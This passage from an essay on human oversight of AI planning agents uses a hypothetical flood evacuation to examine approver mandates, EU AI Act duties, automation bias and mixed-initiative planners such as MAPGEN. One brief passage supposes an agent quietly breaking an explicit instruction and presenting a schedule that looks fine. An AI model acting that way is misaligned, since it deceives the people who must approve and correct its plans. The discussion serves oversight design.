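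Neither condition includes an approval step. A well-designed agent could track the town's reasons even if nobody approved its individual plans, and an approved plan can fail both conditions. This seems right, and it's a useful correction for anyone who treats the approval button as the whole of human control. But the account leaves many practical questions open. The mayor, the manager and the residents have different reasons, and a plan cannot respond to all of them when they conflict. Requiring "at least one person" is also a low bar, because everyone could still settle on the wrong person.

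### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named that second problem after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they believed the system had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so they had inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

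Air France Flight 447 is a closer match for plan approval. It crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had a little over four minutes to recover and failed. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated Airbus aircraft. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot had met that standard, so the pilots were officially the only part of the system that could have failed.

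The same reasoning could apply to a planning agent. If the agent's job is to present a draft for approval, it has done its job once the draft is on the screen, and the person who approves the draft is responsible for any remaining errors. A supplier whose contract says this has less reason to fix the agent.

Elish objects that the blame stopped with the operators, but doesn't argue that they were blameless. The pilots of Flight 447 had enough height and information to save the aircraft for much of those four minutes. The evidence is a few accidents that Elish picked to illustrate the idea, mostly as the American press covered them, so it can't show how often blame stops with operators. Elish includes a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians had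 no way to see that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it.

An evacuation that went wrong would be much more like the first two cases. The public would know about it immediately, the software would have worked as designed, and a publicly identifiable person would have had the plan in front of them and signed it.

### What the law requires of an approver

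European law has the most detailed rules. The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, who supplies a "high-risk" system, and the deployer, who uses it. In the European Commission's text of the Act, Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

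Together these two articles come close to the list at the start of this section, but neither mentions time, and an officer with excellent training on automation bias can still have only four minutes to decide. A lawyer could argue that "support" includes time. The articles also don't protect an approver who refuses and turns out to be wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, since the bias also depends on design and on the setting in which people work.

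Article 14 also requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. That works for a machine tool, but an evacuation that halts with 6,000 people still on the flood plain isn't in a safe state. For plans like this one, somebody has to prepare a second plan in advance to serve as the safe state.

The Act requires more than one approver only for remote biometric identification systems. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

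These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. The European Union's Regulation 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. It also softened a general duty on organisations, which now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

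Annex III includes systems that dispatch emergency first responders or set priorities among them. It is debatable whether a system that schedules evacuation buses counts. If it does, a European town that started using its agent in 2026 would have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the agent's design changed significantly after December 2027. A language-model agent's design is quite likely to change significantly before 2030.

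Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but under the first two a person can still demand human intervention. Because of the word "solely", an organization could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. The EU's data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2018, which require human oversight to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

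The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. So a score can fall under Article 22 even when a human makes the final decision.

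By analogy, if the agent picked 200 named residents to go to a different shelter and the officer signed the list without checking it, the agent's selection might count as the decision. The analogy is imperfect. In the SCHUFA case, one company produced the score and another used it, and the court worried that applicants would be left unprotected unless the score itself counted as a decision. That gap in protection doesn't arise when a town runs its own agent and makes its own decision. The argument also wouldn't apply to most of the schedule, which moves whole districts and involves no decision about a particular person.

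American defence policy is looser. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. It covers weapon systems, so it has no rules for how a commander should review a course of action that software has drafted for the staff.

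### Whether requiring an approver makes things worse

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes. Second, because the policies still assume that oversight works, they make it acceptable for agencies to adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too faulty or controversial, and they let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to the overseer.

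Green discusses the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a risk score from proprietary software. Loomis could not examine how the software worked. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed the use of such scores, provided that judges received written warnings and did not treat the score as decisive. The judge's discretion became a reason to permit a tool that the defence could not inspect. Green also discusses Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face-recognition match, and the police chief blamed the arrest on sloppy detective work.

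Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that case democratically, and the agency could go ahead only if it was approved. Policy has not moved far in this direction. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

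*The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts that current rules make poor assumptions about human judgement but maintains that oversight is still a necessary safeguard. For plans, a stronger reply to Green is that advance review assesses a tool, whereas every plan is new. A council that examined the agent thoroughly in March can't know that a landslide will block the main road one night in November, so somebody has to be able to stop that night's plan.

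This reply shows that a town needs an approver, but it doesn't answer Green's objection that having one does not make a bad agent acceptable. Green seems to be right about that. If the agent sometimes gets travel times wrong, a town should not be able to defend it by saying that a human checks every plan, unless the town has evidence that the human catches those errors. Green's proposal would require this evidence, so it is compatible with having an approver.

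It is less clear what should happen when the evidence is bad. Courts sentenced people for centuries without risk scores, so a court can stop using them. A town with few planners may only be able to replace a flawed agent with a slower plan that is also flawed, and it should compare the two before giving up the agent. It can at least make that comparison in the dry season, when there is time for a public argument.

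In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) shares the worry that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing their role around distrust of them. Laux's principles include mandates that expire and decisions that several people make together. Joint decisions are harder to fit into an emergency, but an expiring mandate takes little effort and would suit the town well. If the right to approve evacuation plans lapses every year, somebody has to ask every year whether the holder is still fit to use it.

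### Testing the duty officer's mandate

A town can test an approver's mandate with six questions that require no knowledge of AI. The answers here are for the duty officer at three in the morning and, like the rest of the example, are invented.

1. **Who is it tonight?** The rota gives one name and a deputy. This is fine.
2. **What may they refuse without asking anyone?** The officer's instructions say to "confirm" the agent's schedule. This fails. The town should write down that the officer may reject all or part of any draft, and that only the mayor may overrule them, in writing and under the mayor's own name.
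3. **Could they recognise a bad draft?** The officer knows the shelters but has never seen where the travel times come from. The draft should state the source, and the officer should have the dispatcher's number.
4. **When do they read it?** The schedule allows no time for review, so the officer should approve it in parts. Whatever happens to the other 200 people in the largest district, 4,000 are going to the largest shelter. The officer can check the route, send the first 3,000 of those immediately, and study the other two rounds during the 90 minutes before the buses return.
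5. **What happens if they say no?** At present, the town has no other plan. It needs a simpler one on file that staff can run without the agent, even if it is slower.
6. **Who else answers for the result?** Only the officer's name is on the record. It should also name whoever supplied the travel times, whoever set the water level for closing the bridge, and the official who decided to buy the agent.

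The officer passes one of the six questions, although the town could truthfully tell residents that a human approves every evacuation plan. Most of the repairs need little more than paperwork. The fifth takes much more work, because someone has to keep the plan on file up to date and practise it regularly, but the right to refuse means little without that plan.

An officer's standing to refuse a plan is harder to test from documents. The best evidence is what happened to the last person who refused one, particularly if the plan later turned out to be sound. If the town reprimanded that person for the delay, the next officer will know about it and may hesitate to refuse, even if the instructions allow it. If nobody has refused a plan, the drafts may all have been good, or the officers may not believe they are allowed to refuse. A drill using a plan with a deliberate fault serious enough to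 justify refusal would help distinguish between these explanations and give the officer some practice at saying no to a mayor.

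## Giving the planner goals, limits and partial plans

If a manager rejects a finished draft, the town may not have time to redo it. The manager can avoid some of this rework by telling the planner beforehand what the plan must achieve, what it must not do and which parts are already decided. Researchers built several systems for this between the 1990s and the mid-2000s, including one that planned the daily work of two rovers on Mars. Those systems relied on formal rules. Today's agents mostly take instructions in ordinary language, which is much easier for the manager but leaves the agent more to guess.

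### Plans as sets of constraints

A constraint is a condition that a plan has to meet, such as "no bus uses the bridge after hour 6". Each new constraint rules out some of the possible plans. Goals, limits and partial plans all act as constraints, so a person and a machine can work on the same plan by taking turns adding them.

Tate's *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2* describes O-Plan, a planning system from the University of Edinburgh in which the user and the system both add or relax constraints on a shared plan. An agenda lists unsettled issues, including conflicts, and either party can take up an item. A lower layer of software checks times and resources but never makes decisions, so the user can keep track of who is changing what.

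Taking turns matters because people can't state all their constraints at the start, as the TRIPS developers found. *Planning in Complex Worlds via Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Allen, Schubert and Ferguson, 1997) analysed a small sample, one hour of conversation between people solving planning problems together. Suggesting courses of action made up only 23% of the talk. Comparing options made up another 25%, establishing the facts 13% and clearing up misunderstandings 13%.

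The same group built TRAINS-95, which planned train routes in conversation with a user. They deliberately weakened its planner so that users would have to step in. It could only find routes of fewer than four hops, and it chose among them at random. In *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue*, Allen, Miller and colleagues report that all their test subjects solved problems with it after minimal training. People can evidently plan this way, but the test doesn't show that they would help a planner that hadn't been weakened.

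### Authority to plan and permission to execute

People who share a plan with an AI planner still have to decide who is in charge of it. Tate writes that O-Plan's architecture puts neither the user nor the system "in charge", and that people have to add rules of authority. They should explicitly authorise the planner to plan a specific phase of a specific option to a specific level of detail, and give permission to execute separately. For example, a commander might ask for an outline of the deployment phase of one course of action, and order execution of only the mobilisation phase of another.

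The emergency manager could use the same scheme. The manager might let the agent plan the first round of buses street by street, but later rounds only as numbers of buses per district, and let it dispatch only the first round. The manager can extend these permissions as the night goes on.

The first version of O-Plan2 supported only a simple form of this. In *Generation of Multiple Qualitatively Different Plan Options*, Tate, Dalton and Levine later demonstrated a version in which the user could set the planner's authority separately for each course of action. The demonstration was set on Pacifica, a fictional island that the TRIPS project also used. The user asks for a plan to evacuate injured people from three cities in clear weather, then for a plan to do the same in a storm. The storm plan only just meets the deadline. After an explosion at a power station, it must also deal with a gas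 leak and possibly more bombs, which pushes it past the deadline. The user then tries sending medical teams to the cities instead of moving the injured out, and that plan finishes in time.

Coloured lights beside each plan show whether it has problems. The plan with the medical teams raises several warnings, mostly because it uses every available resource of some type. The user marks them all as acceptable, and the lights turn green. In the town's evacuation, the equivalent warning would be that the schedule has no spare seats, which is the warning the manager most needs to think about. O-Plan showed users this kind of warning but let them dismiss it without considering what would happen if a vehicle broke down. The system's developers also wrote the scenario as a script, so it shows what the software could do but not how well an emergency manager would use it.

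### Sketches, advice and plays

A manager often has only part of a plan in mind. PASSAT, a system from the research institute SRI International, let users start with that part. Its main application was planning for special operations forces. *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, by Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, describes how a user could sketch a few tasks, some detailed and some vague, and the system would work out ways to expand them into a complete plan. It drew on templates, which are stored outlines of standard procedures or earlier plans. If no template allowed the sketch to work, the system identified the problems and possible repairs, and the user chose which repairs to make.

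PASSAT also took "advice", meaning general requirements such as using no more than three landing zones. It warned the user about any step that would go against the advice, but the user could drop the advice. Users could override the system's other constraints too. Myers and colleagues give three reasons to do so: the user has newer information, knows the rule is too strict for the situation, or wants to see what would happen. If the agent's map marks a road as closed but the dispatcher has just driven along it, the manager should be able to overrule the map.

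The Playbook approach is named after a sports team's playbook, which lets a coach call a play by name because the players already know roughly what it involves. Christopher Miller described the approach in a paper for Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan's *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005), and worked with Raja Parasuraman and others on a version for a robot game. In the prototype for uncrewed combat aircraft, the user might call "Airfield Denial". This play is predefined as flying in, attacking and flying out, but it still needs a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The user can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planner, or specify any part in detail, down to whether the aircraft fly in formation. Users could create a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

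Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each with a matching duty for the planner. Applied to the evacuation, they look like this:

| Kind of instruction | Example | The planner's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Everyone is in a shelter before the bridge closes | Achieve it by any means, or report that it can't |
| Plan | Run three rounds, starting with the largest district | Follow it, or report that it can't |
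| Something to avoid | Don't use the river road | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| Something to include | The nursing home leaves in the first round | Include it, or report that it can't |
| Policy | Keeping neighbours together matters more than finishing early | Choose the best plan by that measure |

Only the first four require the planner to report failure. A policy assigns values to outcomes, so a planner can score badly on it but can't fail to satisfy it. A manager who wants to hear about any split district should therefore make "don't split districts" a limit, because if it were a policy, the planner could split one without breaking any instruction.

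The aircraft prototype handled plans and things to include, while a separate system for military communications handled policies. In 2005, Miller had no rigorous user trials showing that either system improved performance, and warned that delegating to a poorly matched subordinate can cause more work than it saves. Someone also has to write the plays in a playbook. A town that floods every few years can reasonably do this in the dry season, and a duty officer who has practised "three-round evacuation" will know what to expect when the agent fills in the details.

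### How a planner keeps times flexible

Suppose that a Mars rover has three activities one morning, with these invented limits:

- **Heating** the camera takes 25 minutes and can't start before 8:00.
- **Photographing** the landscape takes 40 minutes and must start within 10 minutes after heating ends, or the camera gets too cold.
- **Transmitting** the pictures takes 20 minutes, comes after photographing, and must fit between 9:30 and 10:00, while a satellite is overhead.

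A planner can treat the three start times as unknowns and each limit as a bound on the gap between two times. If *h*, *p* and *t* are the start times of heating, photographing and transmitting, in minutes after 8:00, then:

*h* ≥ 0

25 ≤ *p* − *h* ≤ 35

*t* − *p* ≥ 40

90 ≤ *t* ≤ 100

Researchers call this a simple temporal network. The planner works through it in both directions. Transmission has to start by 9:40 to finish by 10:00, so photography has to start by 9:00, and heating by 8:35. In the other direction, heating can start at 8:00, so photography can start at 8:25 at the earliest. This gives each activity a window:

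| Activity | Earliest start | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 8:00 | 8:35 |
| Photographing | 8:25 | 9:00 |
| Transmitting | 9:30 | 9:40 |

Every time in a window belongs to at least one valid schedule, but not all combinations of times work. For example, heating at 8:00 and photographing at 9:00 would leave the camera to cool for 35 minutes. The plan is a set of schedules, and the screen shows one of them.

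Suppose the screen shows heating at 8:00, photography at 8:25 and transmission at 9:30, and a person drags photography to 8:50 for better light. Heating now has to start between 8:15 and 8:25. The planner moves it to 8:15, the valid time closest to its original time, and leaves transmission where it is. If the person tries to drag photography to 9:10, photography stops at 9:00.

The network also shows when no schedule can work. If the scientists want a larger picture that takes 100 minutes, the three activities need 145 minutes in sequence, but only 120 are available between 8:00 and 10:00. A good explanation of the conflict would list the activities' durations and order, the earliest start and the end of the satellite pass. It would leave out the cooling limit and the satellite's arrival time, since changing those wouldn't help.

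### Planning the rovers' days

These ideas got a thorough test outside the laboratory starting in January 2004, when NASA landed the rovers Spirit and Opportunity on Mars. The operations team had to produce a new plan for each rover every Martian day. According to NASA's record of *Activity Planning for the Mars Exploration Rovers*, the shortage of planning time led the mission to make a system called MAPGEN a critical part of its ground operations.

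*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how a rover's ground team used the planner. The team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, decide what to do next and send commands. Scientists asked for more observations than the rover could make, so that none of its capacity would go to waste. An engineer called the Tactical Activity Planner used MAPGEN to build a plan from these requests, and presented it at a meeting where scientists and mission specialists criticised it before approving it. The engineer had to understand the plan well enough to defend it and sign off on its validity.

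Plans had to obey flight rules for operating the rover safely. An older NASA tool could simulate a plan and point out violations, but couldn't help fix them. MAPGEN kept the older tool's screen and added a planner that enforced the rules continuously. When the engineer moved one activity, the software moved others as needed to keep the whole plan valid, much as in the heating example. Scientists' wishes for the day, such as leaving at least 30 minutes between measurements of the atmosphere, were entered in a separate editor.

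Some flight rules don't fit into a simple temporal network. If the arm must not move while the rover drives, for example, it can move either before or after the drive. MAPGEN chose an order and then treated it as a constraint. If the arm activity came after the drive, an engineer who dragged the drive later would push the arm activity later too. To swap them, the engineer used a "super-move", which temporarily lifted the ordering. This let the engineer reverse an order the planner had chosen only for convenience, while keeping the safety rule.

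MAPGEN also limited the side effects of an edit. It kept a reference schedule of each activity's last position and looked for a valid plan as close to it as possible. Because the reference schedule didn't have to be valid itself, an engineer could sketch rough times for activities not yet in the plan and ask the software to turn the sketch into a workable plan.

The engineer could choose how much to automate. "Plan all" built a complete plan from the requests. "Plan selected goals" added a few chosen observations to the existing plan, and "place selected goals" put one activity as near as possible to a time that the engineer picked. To respond quickly, the software stopped trying to place an activity when the search took more effort than the activity's priority justified. An activity missing from the plan might therefore still have been possible. When a planner leaves something out, the approver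 should be told whether it was impossible or the search stopped early.

"Plan all" came close to its goal of including as many observations as possible, but engineers rarely used it. Its plans had no intuitive structure, so they were hard to explain at the approval meeting, and they often ignored preferences that nobody had encoded. Adding a few observations at a time led to similar plans, but the engineers understood these because they had watched them develop. Working this way also gave them a complete plan at almost any point, which is useful when a deadline might arrive early.

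This account comes from the system's designers, who don't report a controlled comparison with other ways of planning. But the engineers had a working button that would have saved them effort, and they chose not to press it because they had to answer questions afterwards. Their choice is better evidence than a demonstration because it affected real spacecraft. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that the team was still using MAPGEN every day more than two years into the mission, and that lessons from it had influenced the planning tool for the next Mars rover.

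### Where MAPGEN fell short

The clearest lesson for Bresina and colleagues was that MAPGEN needed better explanations, especially of why it couldn't do something. It could produce a minimal set of constraints that contradicted one another, like the list for the 100-minute picture. In real plans, such a list could contain hundreds of constraints, many of them ordering choices the planner had made itself. Engineers found the lists useful when editing the scientists' constraints, but only the developers used them while building plans, to debug the system. The team later found ways to shorten the lists about tenfold, but someone in a hurry could still have dozens of items to read.

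Users also couldn't state preferences properly. A scientist could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but couldn't say that noon was best. To get closer to noon, an engineer could tighten the limits and try again, which took too long.

MAPGEN never allowed the plan to break a rule, even temporarily, although engineers sometimes wanted to work with an invalid plan while they fixed it. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never got to build it. PASSAT let users override constraints. For an evacuation, it seems best to let the manager explore drafts that break a limit, but to stop the dispatch software from executing such a draft until someone with the authority to relax the limit has done so.

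Engineers also couldn't tell MAPGEN to leave part of the plan unchanged. Staying close to the previous schedule usually protects a person's earlier decisions, but it could still change a departure time the manager has already promised the nursing home. The engineers also wanted to ask about trade-offs, such as what they would have to remove for the rover to drive further.

### When the limits conflict

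Suppose the manager adds a rule that no district may be split between shelters. The shelters still have enough total capacity, but the district of 4,200 cannot fit in any of them because the largest holds 4,000, so no valid plan exists.

The conflict involves four statements: the district has 4,200 people, all of them go to a shelter, they all go to the same one, and no shelter takes more than its capacity. The planner should report these four and leave out the buses and the bridge, which have nothing to do with it. Assuming that the population figure is correct, the town has to relax one of the other three:

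| What the town relaxes | Effect on the schedule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The rule against splitting, for this district only | 4 of the 180 bus runs go to another shelter | 200 people are separated from their neighbours |
| The capacity of the largest shelter | None | The shelter is 5% over its limit, if the official responsible for it agrees |
| The goal of sheltering everyone | 4 fewer bus runs | 200 people have to drive to relatives on high ground |

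The manager makes the choice, but the planner can point out consequences the manager might miss. If 200 people leave by car, the remaining 8,800 need only 176 bus runs. With one bus out of service from the start, the other 59 can still make 177 runs in three rounds, so this option also protects the town against a breakdown. A manager who had dismissed it as abandoning people might reconsider, provided enough residents have cars and somewhere to go.

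If the agent resolved the conflict by itself, it would probably split the district, since that is the easiest way to fit everyone in. The manager would receive a schedule that looked fine but broke an explicit instruction, and might not notice. Reporting only that no valid plan exists would be more honest but not much more useful, because the manager would have to guess which limit to change.

Once the manager chooses, the planner should change as little as possible. If the manager allows the split, the planner needs to redirect only four bus runs to either of the other shelters, each of which has room for 200 more people. It has no reason to change the other 176 runs, which the manager may already have checked. Allen and Ferguson's *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning* describes how TRIPS, the Rochester evacuation assistant, did this. TRIPS first tried to add new actions while keeping everything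 else fixed. If that failed, it reopened only the task in question, and it replanned everything only as a last resort. The first attempt was enough in the vast majority of cases.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Most of these systems needed experts to describe the domain before anyone could plan. This is slow, and the description is never complete. In another paper for the 2005 workshop, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens observe that designers may not think to include a feature until they see a "solution" that violates it. With a language-model agent, a manager who notices such an omission can type "keep the nursing home together". Nobody has to define a nursing home first, and the agent may already know that the residents need vehicles with wheelchair access.

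But "together" could mean on the same bus, in the same round or in the same shelter. If the home has 60 residents and a bus has 50 seats, they can't all ride on the same bus. The sentence also doesn't specify whether this is a firm limit or a preference, or who may relax it. Users of a formal planner have to settle some of these questions before it can start, whereas a language-model agent can choose an interpretation and carry on.

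TRIPS took spoken instructions, and even simple ones could be ambiguous. "Send truck one to Abyss instead of Bath", where both are towns on Pacifica, could change the goal of the trip or only the route. The software looked for the part of the plan that sent truck one to Bath, then checked whether reaching Bath was itself an objective. This failed when the user had suggested an action without mentioning its purpose, and Allen and Ferguson list such unstated goals among the major causes of failure. Untrained users had a good chance of producing a useful plan, but took as long as they would have with a human partner. The Pacifica setting was also favourable, since Ferguson and Allen chose it partly because the task is clear and the quality of a plan is easy to measure (*The Pacifica Domain*).

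Current models are much better at guessing unstated goals, but even a correct guess is a decision that the manager hasn't seen. A town could combine the two approaches by having the agent turn the manager's instructions into a short list of constraints, each marked as a limit or a preference. The manager would correct the list before the agent drafted anything, and an ordinary program could then check every draft against it. The check would catch a district that the agent had split against instructions, but it would miss a requirement that nobody had thought to mention.

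### When agents ask

An agent can ask about a missing requirement, but studies from 2025 found that language models often failed to do so. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from programming problem descriptions and gave coding agents a simulated user who knew the missing information. The agents struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. When they did ask, their performance improved by up to 74% compared with working alone.

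Choosing the right question is a separate skill. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that lacked exactly one piece of information and had them pick the question that would supply it. The best models did well on simple mathematics but were right only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Models could fail to pick the right question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts.

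Supplying details gradually can also cause trouble, although people naturally plan this way. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared giving models a complete instruction at once with giving it over several turns. Performance fell by 39% on average when the instruction was spread out, partly because the models attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on that answer. A manager who mentions the bridge, then the shelters, then the nursing home could get a worse plan than one who lists all three at the start. After a late correction, it may be safer to give the agent the full list of constraints again than to rely on the conversation so far.

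All three studies tested models well out of date, so their figures probably understate what current agents can do. More recent evidence from actual use is more encouraging. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. That doesn't show that it asked about the right things, and a duty officer at night has less time for questions than a programmer.

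An agent that asks about everything would use up the town's spare time. The agent can choose its questions using the rule for sorting decisions, with two added conditions: different answers must lead to substantially different plans, and the agent must be unable to look the answer up. For example, it should ask "May I split the largest district, and if so, who goes elsewhere?" but not what order the streets should go in. For anything in between, the agent can draft the plan on a stated assumption, but the manager can correct that assumption only if they notice it in the finished draft.

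## Choosing whether the person or the machine proposes first

So far the agent has written every draft, even when the manager supplied the goals and limits. The manager could also sketch a plan before seeing the agent's, or the agent could comment on the manager's plan without offering its own, or the agent could produce five drafts at once. The order can change the final plan, even with the same people and the same data, because it affects which facts people look at.

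### Thirty pilots and three designs

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for changing a flight's route in the air to avoid storms. The pilots had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average. The tool showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and worked out the time and fuel for any route. Each pilot learned one of three designs, with ten pilots per design:

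- **Sketching.** The pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival times.
- **Constraints.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic.** The pilot had both of those tools, but the computer also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case.

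All 30 pilots worked through the same four cases, thinking aloud. The table shows how many in each group chose the route, or the side of the storm, that the computer suggested to the automatic group.

| Case | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pass close to the north of a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Pass north of a storm, with a tailwind | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Go east, between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
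| 4. Pass north of a storm that is drifting north-east | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 3, thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, some of them too tall to fly over. Because the computer treated the forecast as certain, it suggested an eastern route through the gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged. A western route was better, but four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the eastern route chose it. So did three of the ten who set constraints and one of the ten who only sketched.

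*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, another account of these pilots by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes one design as having caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these choices. By a chi-square test, the kind they used in Case 1, a difference at least this large would occur about 30% of the time if the design had no effect.

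The statistical evidence is much stronger in Case 1, where differences that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but no pilot chose a bad route in that case. The experiment therefore shows quite convincingly that a machine's proposal changes what people choose, but only suggests that it makes them choose badly.

### Why pilots accepted the poor route

Layton and colleagues reject the obvious explanation that the pilots trusted the computer and stopped thinking. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group, who saw a suggestion, worked out more than one kind of route, such as one to the east and one to the west. Only five pilots in the sketching group and three in the constraints group did so. Four pilots in the automatic group still took the poor route.

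Several of the pilots came up with the western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence along its last third. They had no third route in mind, so they went back to the computer's, apparently without considering that the storms on either side of it might move. The computer's suggestion had become the default, and they held it to a lower standard than the alternative. One pilot said in the debriefing that he preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen.

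In Case 1, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but they examined the route differently. Pilots who were sketching had to choose at one navigation point between turning towards the destination and continuing further north. They zoomed in to decide, and saw that the shorter leg passed close to the storm's forecast position. They then asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten chose a wider detour. Most pilots in the other two groups looked at the computer's complete route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine.

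The sketching group thought about uncertainty without being told to, because they had to make a decision that depended on it. Similarly, an evacuation manager who plans the first bus route by hand has to decide whether to send buses through the dip in the river road, and may remember that it floods. Reading "round trip: 90 minutes" would give the manager no particular reason to think of the dip.

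Layton and colleagues hadn't predicted the result of Case 1, and they admit that they made the same mistake as the automatic group. They had looked at the computer's route without considering how the uncertain weather would affect it. Designers who decide what an approver needs to see may well overlook the same things the approver does, so they should watch people use the screen before relying on it.

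### What the pilots lost by working alone

Case 2 is evidence against making people do everything themselves. The storm to the south looked smaller, but a southern route had a headwind and a northern one had a tailwind. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north.

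Three sketching pilots never opened the wind display. Eight of the ten had worked out routes on both sides, so at least two of the four who went south had a northern route to compare with their choice. Lack of exploration therefore doesn't explain the whole result.

Sketching also went wrong in Case 3. One pilot went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another, working without the computer's help, chose the same poor eastern route it would have suggested. At each navigation point he picked the next leg that looked clearer and never compared whole routes. Layton and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to tell designers to avoid automation to keep people involved, since people who do all the work make their own mistakes.

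In Case 4, the northern route was slightly faster and used about 2% less fuel, but the storm was moving toward it. Ten of the 30 pilots went south to be safe. Neither choice was wrong, because the pilots were weighing fuel against risk. Two of the ten were in the automatic group and four were in each of the other two groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it were real, it would mean that a machine's first proposal can influence a judgement about values as well as a calculation, which would be worrying for a town deciding which 200 people must go to a different shelter.

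### Dispatchers and military planners

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground and might be harder to influence than pilots. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) covers both studies, 57 people in all, and concludes that a recommendation early in a person's own evaluation can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. Adding a second profession makes the finding more credible, but both studies used the same software, and dividing 27 dispatchers among three designs left even smaller groups than in the pilot study.

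*Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, describes a program that lists ways an enemy might arrange its forces, given the user's assumptions about the enemy's position, resources and habits. The researchers tested it on 18 people with military experience. In one of three scenarios, the program's list had a serious gap because it left out every arrangement in which the enemy defended all the approaches.

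In two of the three methods, participants made a list by hand before seeing the program's. They could then choose between the two lists or revise their own. In the third, they saw the program's list before making theirs.

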